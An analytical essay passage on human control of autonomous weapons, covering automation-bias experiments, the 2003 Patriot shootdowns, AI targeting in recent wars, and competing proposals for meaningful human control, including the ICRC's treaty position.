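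### The soldier that critics have in mind

Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps fear and anger out of his decisions. Heller rewrites a Human Rights Watch example in which a soldier meets a frightened mother whose children are playing with toy guns. In his version, the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and recently saw a friend die. The children are 15-year-old boys, and there is heavy fighting nearby. The recruit may well mistake the mother's fear for anger, or fire before thinking.

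Heller supports this with a large body of psychological research. In one study, 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody could positively identify as combatants. In another, 49 minutes of demanding mental work made soldiers 16% more likely to shoot at a target by mistake. American cadets who had just seen a picture of a Middle Eastern man in traditional dress mistook tools for guns more often. Holding a gun made students more likely to see one in somebody else's hands.

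These studies are good evidence that a human presence doesn't guarantee humane decisions. They don't show how a machine would have done on the same tests, so Heller's conclusion that autonomous weapons will eventually obey the law better than soldiers is a forecast. Most of the studies also concern a tired or frightened person with a rifle, whereas the officer who approves a weapon's targets may be rested and far from danger.

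Distance doesn't remove every bias, though. In August 2021, the US military expected a suicide attack in Kabul from a particular make and model of car. Drone operators watched a car that matched, and the strike on it killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The general who investigated blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that fits existing beliefs. The operators disregarded the fact that an American nutrition charity worked at that location and that people were moving about the compound in unexpected ways.

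Arkin, the roboticist who built the ethical governor, uses such findings to argue for machines. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is surer of its target, and it won't take revenge for a dead friend. It also need not make new information fit an earlier assumption, as Arkin thinks the crew of the USS Vincennes did in 1988, when the American warship shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

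The Vincennes strongly supports Arkin's case, because on this account the crew would have done better to trust the machine. But he claims only that robots could behave better than frightened soldiers, and whether they do depends on what their designers build. A network that has learned to rely on canvas covers also fits new trucks into an old pattern, even without fear or fatigue.

### One mistake in many copies

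A common reply to Heller and Arkin is that soldiers make scattered mistakes, while every copy of a program makes the same one. Suppose an army has 200 checkpoints, and a man carrying a camera tripod approaches each one every day. A soldier has a 1 in 200 chance of mistaking the tripod for a rocket launcher and killing him, so one man dies each day on average.

Suppose sentry guns replace the soldiers. Engineers update the software every day, and one update in 200 contains a flaw that makes the guns treat every tripod as a launcher. The average is still one death a day, but nobody dies for months, and then all 200 men die on the same day. Tests on most days would have found nothing wrong.

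Engineers can also correct every copy at once, which no army can do with its soldiers. Soldiers' mistakes are not fully independent either, because soldiers share training, orders and prejudices. The American cadets tended to err in the same direction because they had absorbed the same stereotype.

The reply is a better argument for keeping a person at each checkpoint to approve the gun's targets. Two hundred people are unlikely to all mistake a tripod for a launcher on the same morning, so most of the men would live. But if those people have learned to approve whatever the gun selects instead of judging the tripod for themselves, the software flaw will kill nearly as many men as it would have without human approval.

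### Experiments on machine advice about force

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability warrants. The opposite fault, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested whether people relied too much on AI advice in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants it could make mistakes, but they did not know that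 its advice was random, and they never learned which answers were right.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, from a university | 423, online |
| Correct before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, participants did worse than chance after the robot contradicted them. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants changed their minds in 67.9% of cases when the robot that disagreed was an expressive humanoid, and in 65.1% when it was a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box. The text box probably resembles military software more closely.

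Changing an answer to match the robot's can be rational. Suppose someone remembers the symbol correctly 72% of the time and believes the robot is right 80% of the time. When they disagree, one of them must be right. Given that belief, the probability that it is the robot is (0.8 × 0.28) / (0.8 × 0.28 + 0.2 × 0.72), or about 61%, so changing the answer makes sense. The participants in the second experiment did rate the robot as more capable than themselves, at 3.8 out of 5 against 2.9, but they were wrong to believe this without any evidence.

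The same arithmetic shows why human approval can add nothing even when the machine is good. Someone who always defers to a more accurate machine is exactly as accurate as the machine. She can improve on it only if she can tell which of its answers are wrong. Holbrook's participants could do this to a slight degree, since they were less likely to defer when their first answer had been right.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a larger and more varied group of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

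People who knew the least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after receiving its advice, compared with 25% for those with a little more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer is not always a mistake, and many participants had good reason to take advice, since in the practice rounds participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 of five aircraft, barely more than they would have by guessing.

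Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test in 2025 to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials with an AI adviser, and the civilians in 9.0%. For only the trials in which the advice was wrong, and after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

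This is encouraging, but military training may not explain the gap. The cadets were already better at the task, with 77% correct in practice compared with the civilians' 52%, and the adjustment accounts for that only roughly. They also took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference.

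The cadets' trust also depended on what the researchers told them about the adviser. They changed 8.5% of their answers when they read that it had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when they read that it was still in training. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, the habit an army would want if the label were accurate. In the experiment, however, the advice was equally random under both labels, so the cadets were relying on a description that had no bearing on its quality. A contractor's exaggerated test results might mislead them in the same way.

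Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Since only about half of the advice was correct, this would mean that participants rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes many people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine, or algorithm aversion, from confidence in one's own answer.

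People seem more sceptical when a machine gives moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical advice for military decisions, participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood right and wrong, and none mentioned following it blindly. The study relied on participants' accounts of their own reasoning, whereas Holbrook and colleagues measured what people did. Even if those accounts are accurate, the scepticism may not extend to a targeting system, whose output looks like a factual finding that a person is a fighter. An officer may accept that finding without feeling that she has handed over a moral decision.

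None of these volunteers closely resembles a trained operator. They knew nobody would die, and they had no colleagues or legal adviser to consult. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures. The cadets are closer, but they were students with an average age of about 23, identifying aircraft from drawings of three features. An experienced operator would know much more about the targets and the system's record.

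That experience could make an operator better or worse at catching mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. We therefore can't tell from the experiments how often an experienced operator would approve a wrong target. They do show that people free to overrule a machine may give up their own correct answers because it disagrees.

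### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base. Both crew members died. The Patriot is a missile system that defends against aircraft and missiles, and its computer classifies what the radar detects. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, makes clear that people launched the missile. It also lists what they had to go on:

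- The symbol on their display showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The computer's criteria for this classification were very broad, because they covered the many such missiles available around the world. A Tornado descending towards its airfield met them.
- The battery sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself as a friend, and got no reply. The aircraft's equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used.
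- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked a wider picture of the aircraft around them.

The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had focused mainly on teaching them to recognise threats, not false alarms.

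US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It blamed the misidentification on the failure of the Tornado's equipment. The British inquiry treated that failure as one of many contributing factors, along with the broad criteria, the firing doctrine and the missing communications. The British account is more useful for judging human approval because it explains why the people in the loop could not make up for the equipment failure.

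Both inquiries may be right that the crew acted reasonably under their rules. That makes the case more troubling, because a reasonable human decision added almost nothing to the computer's. The crew had no independent evidence about the aircraft. Its silence seemed to confirm the computer's classification, but the computer had already used that silence as one of its criteria.

Heller describes an earlier experiment in which Patriot operators judged aircraft whose movements gave conflicting signs. The operators made different decisions when the same information came in a different order, and misleading signs influenced them more when they came early. The crew in Kuwait first saw a symbol for an incoming missile, about as strong a first impression as a display can give.

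On 2 April, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* reported that this would be the third known time in the war that a Patriot had failed to distinguish friend from enemy. According to the published summary of the US investigation, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries each reported detecting an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre. The centre, which "had to quickly launch" an interceptor, ordered one battery to prepare to fire.

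The staff in the command centre must have found two reports much more convincing than one. If each battery wrongly reported a missile once in 100 cases, and the errors were independent, both would be wrong about the same aircraft once in 10,000 cases, but if both followed the same flawed criteria, they might be wrong together once in 100. The published summary does not include the reason the batteries misidentified the jet, so a shared flaw is only one possible explanation.

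A press report preserved by the AI Incident Database says the findings took more than 20 months to appear. In it, White's father, a former combat pilot in Vietnam, says he does not hold the operators responsible.

A fully automatic Patriot battery in Kuwait would presumably have fired on the Tornado too, perhaps sooner, because the aircraft met the computer's criteria. The British inquiry thought that those criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The people who set them made their mistake in advance, with no missile coming towards them, which is evidence against the hope that decisions made calmly at design time will be better. A human operator with a working link to headquarters might have known about the Tornado.

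### Iran and Ukraine

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. Kahn and colleagues, citing Bloomberg, write that US Central Command reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. Maven passed information to senior commanders within minutes, which had once taken hours or days. By this account, people still made the decisions, so Maven was a decision-support system.

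How much the software contributed is less certain. Responsible Statecraft's opinion article *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* says that Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and credited AI with the pace. The command had an interest in making both claims. Even if they are true, they don't show which targets the software proposed and which planners had selected before the war.

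Responsible Statecraft concludes that people cannot verify enough targets for 1,000 strikes in a day. Whether they can depends on how many people do the checking. Before 2026, according to Kahn and colleagues, an American corps with Maven and 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. If 2,000 people split 1,000 targets over a 12-hour shift, each target would get 24 hours of staff time. With 20 people, each would get about 14 minutes. Responsible Statecraft may be right, but the number of strikes alone can't establish that, and nobody has published how many people checked the targets in Iran.

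The same uncertainty applies to Lavender's reported review times. Kahn and colleagues, citing The Washington Post, think these were probably wrong and attribute the strikes to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders chose to accept. If so, the officers may have had longer to decide, but they were applying a standard that commanders had already set.

In Ukraine, electronic jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so some drones can lock on to a vehicle the pilot has marked on screen and steer themselves over the last stretch. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, because a human has approved the target, perhaps a few seconds before impact. But once the link is cut, the pilot cannot call off the attack if a child walks up to the vehicle. And if the drone loses sight of the vehicle behind trees and locks on to another, nobody has approved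 the second one.

There is less evidence that drones have selected targets by themselves. Heller says the Russian Lancet and the Ukrainian Punisher can attack without human intervention, but adds that it is unclear whether anyone has used them that way, because a person normally supervises the mission. Activists cited in a November 2026 Associated Press report, carried by WFTV, say that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few conflict zones, though not widely. A video of a hit would rarely show whether a pilot or the software chose the target.

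### What makes approval real

Human approval makes strikes more accurate only if the person rejects wrong targets at a higher rate than right ones. Suppose a system proposes 100 targets, ten of them wrong. One officer rejects eight of the wrong targets and five of the right ones, which leaves two mistakes among 87 strikes. Another rejects 20 targets roughly at random, and eight of the remaining 80 are still wrong. An army could truthfully report that the second officer rejected a fifth of the machine's proposals, but the strikes he approved are as likely to be mistaken as if he had approved everything.

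A person can do what the first officer does only if she has information that the machine did not supply. If she sees only a score of 0.93 and the picture the system calculated it from, she has little basis for disagreeing. A report from troops who can see the building may give her much more. The British inquiry thought the Patriot crew would probably have identified the Tornado as friendly if they had had a better picture of the surrounding operations. Agreement from a second source may add almost no evidence if that source is another copy of the same software.

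She also needs enough time to use the information. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, a commentary on drones that accompany piloted aircraft, warns that a pilot who receives a rapidly produced list of targets in combat might overlook a civilian aircraft on it. Extra time helps only if the person spends it looking for signs that the target is wrong. The operators in Kabul had time to watch people moving around the compound, but they still interpreted what they saw as signs of the attack they expected.

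An operator's ability to refuse a target depends partly on the consequences of refusing. The Patriot crew could have held fire, but if the missile had been real, it might have killed them. An officer behind the lines risks less, yet she may still approve a doubtful target if her superiors demand more strikes, or if they investigate every refusal but no approvals. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures may also call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants. An officer who follows such a procedure may have no automation bias, in which case the fault lies with whoever wrote the procedure.

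What a human check achieves also depends on how many targets each officer has to review. If a proper check takes half an hour, one officer can do 16 in an eight-hour shift. If new software proposes 100 targets in that time, the army needs seven officers to check them properly. If it keeps only one, she has less than five minutes for each target.

A more accurate system makes the remaining mistakes harder for the operator to catch. If she checks 100 targets a shift and one in 1,000 is wrong, she will see about one mistake every ten shifts, and the review by Lyell and Coiera suggests that people are worst at catching errors in systems this reliable. An army might reasonably accept this when the targets are missiles over an empty sea. When the targets may turn out to be people's homes, it would have to give her fewer cases or more colleagues, and so lose some of the speed it bought the software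 for.

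## Designs that keep human judgement in the use of force

People were in control of the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado, so requiring a human final say would not have saved its crew. Several writers have therefore tried to work out what kind of human control is worth having and how to design weapons that preserve it. They disagree mainly about whether someone must consider each target or a careful judgement before the mission can be enough. A good test of their proposals is the case of the farmer who died in his truck six hours after a commander released a munition that nobody could recall.

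### Meaningful human control

In March 2013 a British defence minister told parliament that weapons would always be under human control. Two years earlier, his ministry's doctrine had described an unmanned aircraft that fired on the basis of its own sensors as only a small technical step away, and as entirely legal if its software properly assessed the law's principles. Both positions can be true if setting a weapon's parameters counts as control. Article 36 replied that this was not enough, because nobody envisages a weapon for which humans set no parameters at all. It asked the government to commit itself to "meaningful human control over individual attacks", a phrase that Article 36 (2016) says it coined. The organisation named three requirements:

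- The operator and planners have adequate information about the target area, the reason the system proposed a particular object, the aims of the mission and the effects the weapon will have there.
- A person starts the attack by a positive action.
- Those who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the outcome.

A single attack may include several objects, but on this view control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need timely consideration. Article 36 (2015) added that a person who presses a button when a computer prompts her is not in meaningful control.

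The commander in the truck case took a positive action at noon, and her superiors could hold her to account for it. She lacked meaningful control because she did not know why the munition selected the farmer's truck or what was happening on the road at six. A data link could have given her that information. She could also have used a weapon that searched a small enough area, for a short enough time, that what she knew at launch was still true when it attacked. People already justify the use of ships' anti-missile guns on these grounds, and Article 36 criticised British doctrine for not specifying how tight such limits must be.

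Article 36 did not say either. Experts convened by the ICRC in 2014 recognised the importance of human control but were less clear about what would make it meaningful. The Dutch government later held that commanders could exercise meaningful control while planning an attack, a view that would probably have allowed the six-hour search for trucks.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, draw their definition of such control from the philosophy of free will. They build on Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people control an action if it comes from their own capacity to respond to reasons, even if the action has causes. On this view, a woman who takes an umbrella because it is raining, and would have left it at home on a dry day, controls what she does even if a scientist could have predicted it.

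Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to machines with two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: someone can trace what the system did back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who understands it well enough to be responsible.

Neither condition requires anyone to approve an attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a person in the loop may lack control because she reacts by reflex when a light goes on, or does not understand what the machine can do.

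A warship's gun on the open sea passes both tests. The crew's reason for firing is that something fast is about to hit the ship, and the gun's radar detects this by measuring the object's speed and path. If the object turned away, the gun would stop targeting it. The captain knows what the gun reacts to and chose to switch it on. Near a busy airport, the same gun might fail the tracking test, because speed and path would distinguish missiles from aircraft less reliably.

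The munition that killed the farmer fails the tracking test. The commander wanted to destroy trucks because they carried ammunition. If they had carried furniture, she would have had no reason to destroy them, but the munition would have behaved the same way. It may still pass the tracing test, if she understood that it would attack anything with six wheels, the right length and the right heat. The version with a trained network fails both tests, because nobody knew that the network relied on canvas covers. To pass the tracking test, the munition would have to detect what a truck was carrying, or the commander would have to use it only where six-wheeled vehicles reliably carried ammunition.

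These conditions restrict where an army can use a weapon and count against any learned system that nobody understands, but they don't slow an attack or require a data link. However, they don't establish how responsive a weapon must be. A munition that recognised furniture, but not a load of hospital patients, would still miss facts that matter, though soldiers miss such facts too. The conditions also leave unclear whose reasons count. A commander who wants to terrorise villagers has reasons too, and a weapon that killed the villagers would respond to her reasons. The word "moral" presumably excludes her, but decent officers also disagree, for instance about how much danger soldiers should accept to spare civilians. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, also finds an ambiguity in the account and tries to resolve it.

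### A strict default with agreed exceptions

Amoroso, the legal scholar who objected to assigning values to targets, and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini start from the purpose of human control. They give the human three roles and think control is meaningful only if it secures all three.

The human operator must stop the weapon when it fails. In tests, vision systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors a person would be unlikely to make. So a machine that outperforms soldiers on average may still make mistakes that a soldier would have caught.

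The human must also be accountable. Amoroso and Tamburrini use Himmelreich's account of a commander's control, but point out that a commander has such control only if she can be confident that the battlefield resembles her picture of it. If the battlefield is too confused for that, she can later plead that she could not have known. They don't think state compensation makes up for this loss of accountability, because criminal punishment also declares that an act was wrong.

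Finally, the human must act as a moral agent, so that a decision to kill comes from someone who can value a life.

Amoroso and Tamburrini then adapt a scale by Noel Sharkey, a critic of autonomous weapons:

| What the human does | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Selects the target and starts the attack | Does not select targets |
| Chooses which target to attack | Suggests several targets |
| Approves or refuses the attack | Selects the target |
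| Can override the program and abort | Selects and attacks |
| Nothing after activation | Selects and attacks |

By default, a human would have to select the target or choose it from the program's suggestions. States could agree on exceptions that specify what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Amoroso and Tamburrini would consider letting an operator merely supervise a weapon that only defends against objects such as incoming shells. An operator's approval might be enough for a planned strike on a target that people had already chosen, since the operator would only have to confirm that nothing has changed. It might also be enough for attacks on people in places without civilians, where the operator could still check for wounded soldiers. The case for strict control is stronger if a weapon loiters, learns or belongs to a swarm.

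Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out weapons that attack without any human involvement after activation, unless the area and time are so limited that a person has still clearly chosen the targets, as when someone fires a salvo at one particular line of tanks. The British Brimstone missile is harder to classify because one of its modes searches for targets inside a box that the operator draws. They would not exempt this mode. They add that the early Brimstone, which had only this mode, did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and that in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person select the target by laser.

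The default would have prohibited the munition in the truck case because it loitered, attacked vehicles with people in them and had no link to an operator. If the munition had carried a link and a camera, an operator would have had to select the farmer's truck herself, and she might have seen the wardrobe. That would have depended partly on how carefully she looked, since people often defer to machines. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore want systems to show operators why they propose a target, and operators to be trained in how those systems fail.

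This proposal relies on communications more than any of the others. An enemy who jams the link stops the attack, which protects the farmer but also every ammunition truck behind him. The default also slows attacks to human speed. Amoroso and Tamburrini regard that as a benefit, because opposing machines would be less likely to escalate a fight before anyone could intervene. The military disadvantage may be smaller than it looks. The report of the ICRC meeting suggests that supervised weapons are likely to be more useful than fully autonomous ones, because armed forces want systematic control over their use of force.

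The model allows an operator to supervise a defensive weapon in a "sufficiently structured" setting, but nobody has defined such a setting. The scale also ranks forms of human involvement without accounting for what the human knows. An officer who picks one of three houses on a list may know no more about the target than an officer who approves a single house. If exceptions require consensus, one government could block an exception for another's anti-missile guns, which gives states that own such guns a reason to stay out of the agreement.

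### Decisions recorded before the mission

A strict default may leave an army with no usable weapon underwater or under heavy jamming. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) asks whether a commander could instead make a responsible decision beforehand. Her model is the advance care directive, in which a patient records which treatments she would want if she became unable to decide. In an advance control directive, a commander would record what a weapon may do while nobody can reach it.

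The commander would first rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced officers. They would slow down a fast engagement to examine each decision, and speed up a long patrol to keep their attention on the important moments. From these rehearsals they would set the conditions under which the weapon may attack. On the mission, the weapon would compare its readings with the rehearsed scenarios, follow the corresponding instructions and keep a log for later review.

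Devitt lists nine things that a directive should cover:

- the weapon's capabilities and weaknesses;
- the terrain, weather and other conditions it needs;
- the missions the directive authorises;
- legal obligations;
- the commander's goals and attitude to risk;
- who is responsible for what, including any nearby soldiers who should watch the weapon and intervene;
- safety procedures;
- the recovery of damaged machines;
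- the records the weapon must keep.

Devitt argues only that any justified use of an autonomous weapon should have such a document, not that any particular attack would be justified. The preparation matters as much as the signature. Lawyers give more weight to a patient's directive if she was well informed and discussed it repeatedly with doctors. Similarly, Devitt thinks a commander who received only part of the relevant information could not be fully responsible for what she signed.

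During a rehearsal for the attack on the supply road, an officer who knew the area might have asked what would happen if families came back for their belongings. The commander could then have set the mission to end at two o'clock, or told the munition to ignore trucks travelling alone. If nobody had asked, the farmer would still have died, but investigators could have found out who accepted a six-hour mission and what they knew.

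A directive therefore moves the judgement earlier and may also improve it. A commander who has rehearsed for two days has probably thought harder than an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds. But the directive still binds the commander's discretion, as Lieblich would object, unless someone near the weapon, or linked to it, can notice what the rehearsals missed.

Devitt acknowledges that research on the medical precedent, advance care directives, has largely failed to link them to the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and in ways that patients did not foresee. She replies that engineers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it won't depart from what was agreed. That seems as much a weakness as a strength, since a nurse who sees that a directive plainly doesn't fit can call the family. And unlike a patient, who accepts risks for herself, a commander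 accepts them for other people. Devitt answers that commanders risk legal liability and lasting psychological harm. Commanders therefore have a reason to be careful, but the farmer still has no say in the risks they accept.

An army that uses directives needs no data link and can attack at machine speed. It needs time to prepare them, though it could reuse much of the work for later missions. The method is least useful when the situation is new. Devitt herself mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed plan nearly led the British to disaster. Writing under her new surname, Conroy (2024) notes in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* that people disagree about how predictable a weapon must be, and that AI-enabled attacks that caused some of the most shocking civilian harm did exactly what their human planners intended.

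### Certificates instead of control

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, doubts that human control at the moment of attack is worth requiring. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she points out that such control could mean launching a weapon from 4,000 miles away, or watching it until impact in conditions where people often make mistakes. She cites two attacks that humans controlled as support.

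In April 1994, American F-15 pilots patrolling northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar aircraft had let the Black Hawks into the area, but the controller who was talking to the fighters didn't know this. One investigation found 130 human errors.

In May 1999, during NATO's war with Yugoslavia, the US Air Force dropped a satellite-guided bomb on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates, in part because of faulty maps, and reviewers failed to notice the error.

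Cummings draws different lessons for moving and fixed targets. When people have to identify a moving target in seconds, human control is unreliable, but in 2019 she thought machines were worse, because vision networks misidentified ordinary vehicles seen from unusual angles, which are common on a battlefield. For a fixed and well-mapped target, she argues that the judgement that matters is made when senior officials and their lawyers approve the target. A tired pilot under fire adds little to that judgement, so she considers a Tomahawk cruise missile the better choice.

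Cummings proposes certification at two levels. First, a senior decision-maker would certify that a target is legitimate under stated conditions. Second, tests would have to show that the weapon identifies such targets, and responds to changes, better than humans would in similar circumstances. She would also end American manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

Her cases support this only in part. A machine that could tell a Black Hawk from an Iraqi helicopter might have saved 26 people. In Belgrade, however, the bomb went where its users had sent it, so it would have kept its certificate. The failure was in the human approval that her plan relies on. She replies that at least it was clear who was accountable.

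A more general objection is that a certificate covers a type of case. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* calls for human control of individual attacks, not just overall operations. Suppose tests show that a munition destroys one civilian truck for every 100 military trucks, while drone crews destroy three. The munition deserves a certificate by Cummings's standard, but nobody who issued it considered the farmer whose truck is destroyed. Cummings could answer that a pilot's licence also covers a type of case, which is true, but a licensed pilot still looks at each truck before attacking it.

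A profile based on wheels, length and heat would presumably fail her test on a road with farm traffic. The authority might then certify the munition only for roads without civilians. The commander believed this road had none, so the farmer would still have died under a valid certificate unless its terms required someone to keep checking for civilians.

A certified weapon loses no speed and needs no communications link to an operator, which makes the proposal attractive to armed forces. But certifying one is difficult because, as Cummings admits, engineers do not know how to test learned systems for possible errors, and the international standards she wants don't exist. "Better than humans" is also vague, because it could mean better than a rested drone crew with an hour of video or a frightened pilot with ten seconds.

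### Values in the design process

By the time a weapon is ready for certification, engineers have already made many of the choices that affect who is safe. Boshuijzen-van Burken (2023) wants them to examine those choices earlier, using value-sensitive design, a method that Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn developed for computer systems. Designers go back and forth between three kinds of work. In conceptual work, they ask whose values count and what to do when values conflict. In empirical work, they find out what people want, including people who never use the technology but are affected by it. In technical work, they study how particular features help or hinder those values, and change those features.

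Boshuijzen-van Burken uses the safety catch on a gun as an example. Some rifles have a separate lever, while some pistols build the safety into the trigger. Both designs prevent accidental shots, but the built-in version removes the short delay of moving a lever, which might have protected the person being aimed at. She finds similar design choices in an autonomous weapon's thresholds, the number and type of its sensors, and even its battery life.

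People who have lived near a front line could have told the designers of the truck munition that families come back for their furniture, and that farm trucks may have six wheels. The designers might then have added a camera that could see an open load, or a smaller battery. But the method doesn't settle what to do if the army wants six hours of flight and the villagers want one. Boshuijzen-van Burken cites Jacobs and Huldtgren's warning that designers who lack explicit ethical commitments may follow the majority and harm a minority. The designers of a weapon may not even ask the villagers. Umbrello, another advocate of the method, suggests including mainly military stakeholders.

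The method slows down development, though it doesn't slow down an attack or require communications. Military purchasing already takes a long time and leaves little room to change a design. Secrecy may also prevent designers from telling villagers what they are building. Boshuijzen-van Burken found no published case of an autonomous system being taken through all three kinds of work, so there is little evidence about whether the method makes weapons safer.

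### Limits built into the machine

Any of these proposals might lead engineers to put fixed limits into the weapon itself. In the truck case, such limits would have had quite different effects:

- **Kinds of target.** A munition restricted to tanks would have ignored the farmer, but also the trucks it was there to destroy.
- **Area.** A boundary around a stretch of road beyond the last farm would have saved him if he had stayed outside it. The munition has to know where it is, and an enemy can jam or falsify satellite navigation.
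- **Duration.** A one-hour timer would have ended the search at one o'clock.
- **Number of attacks.** A munition that destroys itself attacks only once, so this limit would have changed nothing. On a reusable drone, it could stop a bad profile from killing one returning family after another.
- **A way to abort.** This would have helped only with news of the families and a working link.

A timer mainly helps when conditions change. Suppose ten enemy trucks use the road for every civilian truck that fits the profile, and that ratio stays constant. One attack in 11 will hit a civilian, whether the munition searches for one hour or six. A shorter search mostly means fewer attacks of both kinds. The timer would have saved the farmer because the commander's information was still good at noon and conditions changed later. If she had launched a new munition every hour without checking the road again,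 she would have gained almost nothing.

This is one reason Amoroso and Tamburrini do not think limits on area and time are enough on their own, unless they are very tight. Other critics could object that "limited" is no clearer than "meaningful" until someone specifies how many minutes and kilometres, which depends on the road.

Designers who include an abort command must also decide what the weapon does when it loses contact. If it abandons the attack, an enemy can stop it with a jammer. If it carries on, the commander can't stop it once the enemy jams her link. An army could reasonably choose to have a munition over farmland abandon its attack, but have a gun keep firing when it is defending a ship's crew from missiles.

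## Treaty drafts, national policies and developers' conditions

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the general law of war applies to them. For now, the army that buys a munition decides whether the weapon abandons or continues an attack when it loses its data link. Governments have discussed a treaty in Geneva since 2014, and several of their drafts would turn design choices like this into obligations. Meanwhile, armies follow national policies, and some AI companies have tried to set their own conditions.

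### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC proposes that states ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and limit what other autonomous weapons may attack, where and for how long. It has held this position since 2021 and, as Anews reports, repeated it when the November 2026 conference ended.

The ban on unpredictable weapons would affect designers most. Before delivery, an engineer would have to establish how often the weapon mistakes a civilian truck for a military one, and in what light, terrain and traffic that error rate holds. A munition that kept learning in flight would be very unlikely to meet this requirement. The commander would then have to use the weapon only in the conditions the engineer had tested. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the ICRC contrasted these weapons with a bullet, which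 has a distinct and predictable path. A person who fires a bullet knows what it was meant to hit, even if it misses.

Predictable weapons can still do a lot of harm. If tests show that a munition will hit one civilian truck in every 11 attacks, its users can predict its effects quite well. The ban would therefore prohibit weapons that nobody understands but not those with well-known faults, which would fall under proportionality and the other rules.

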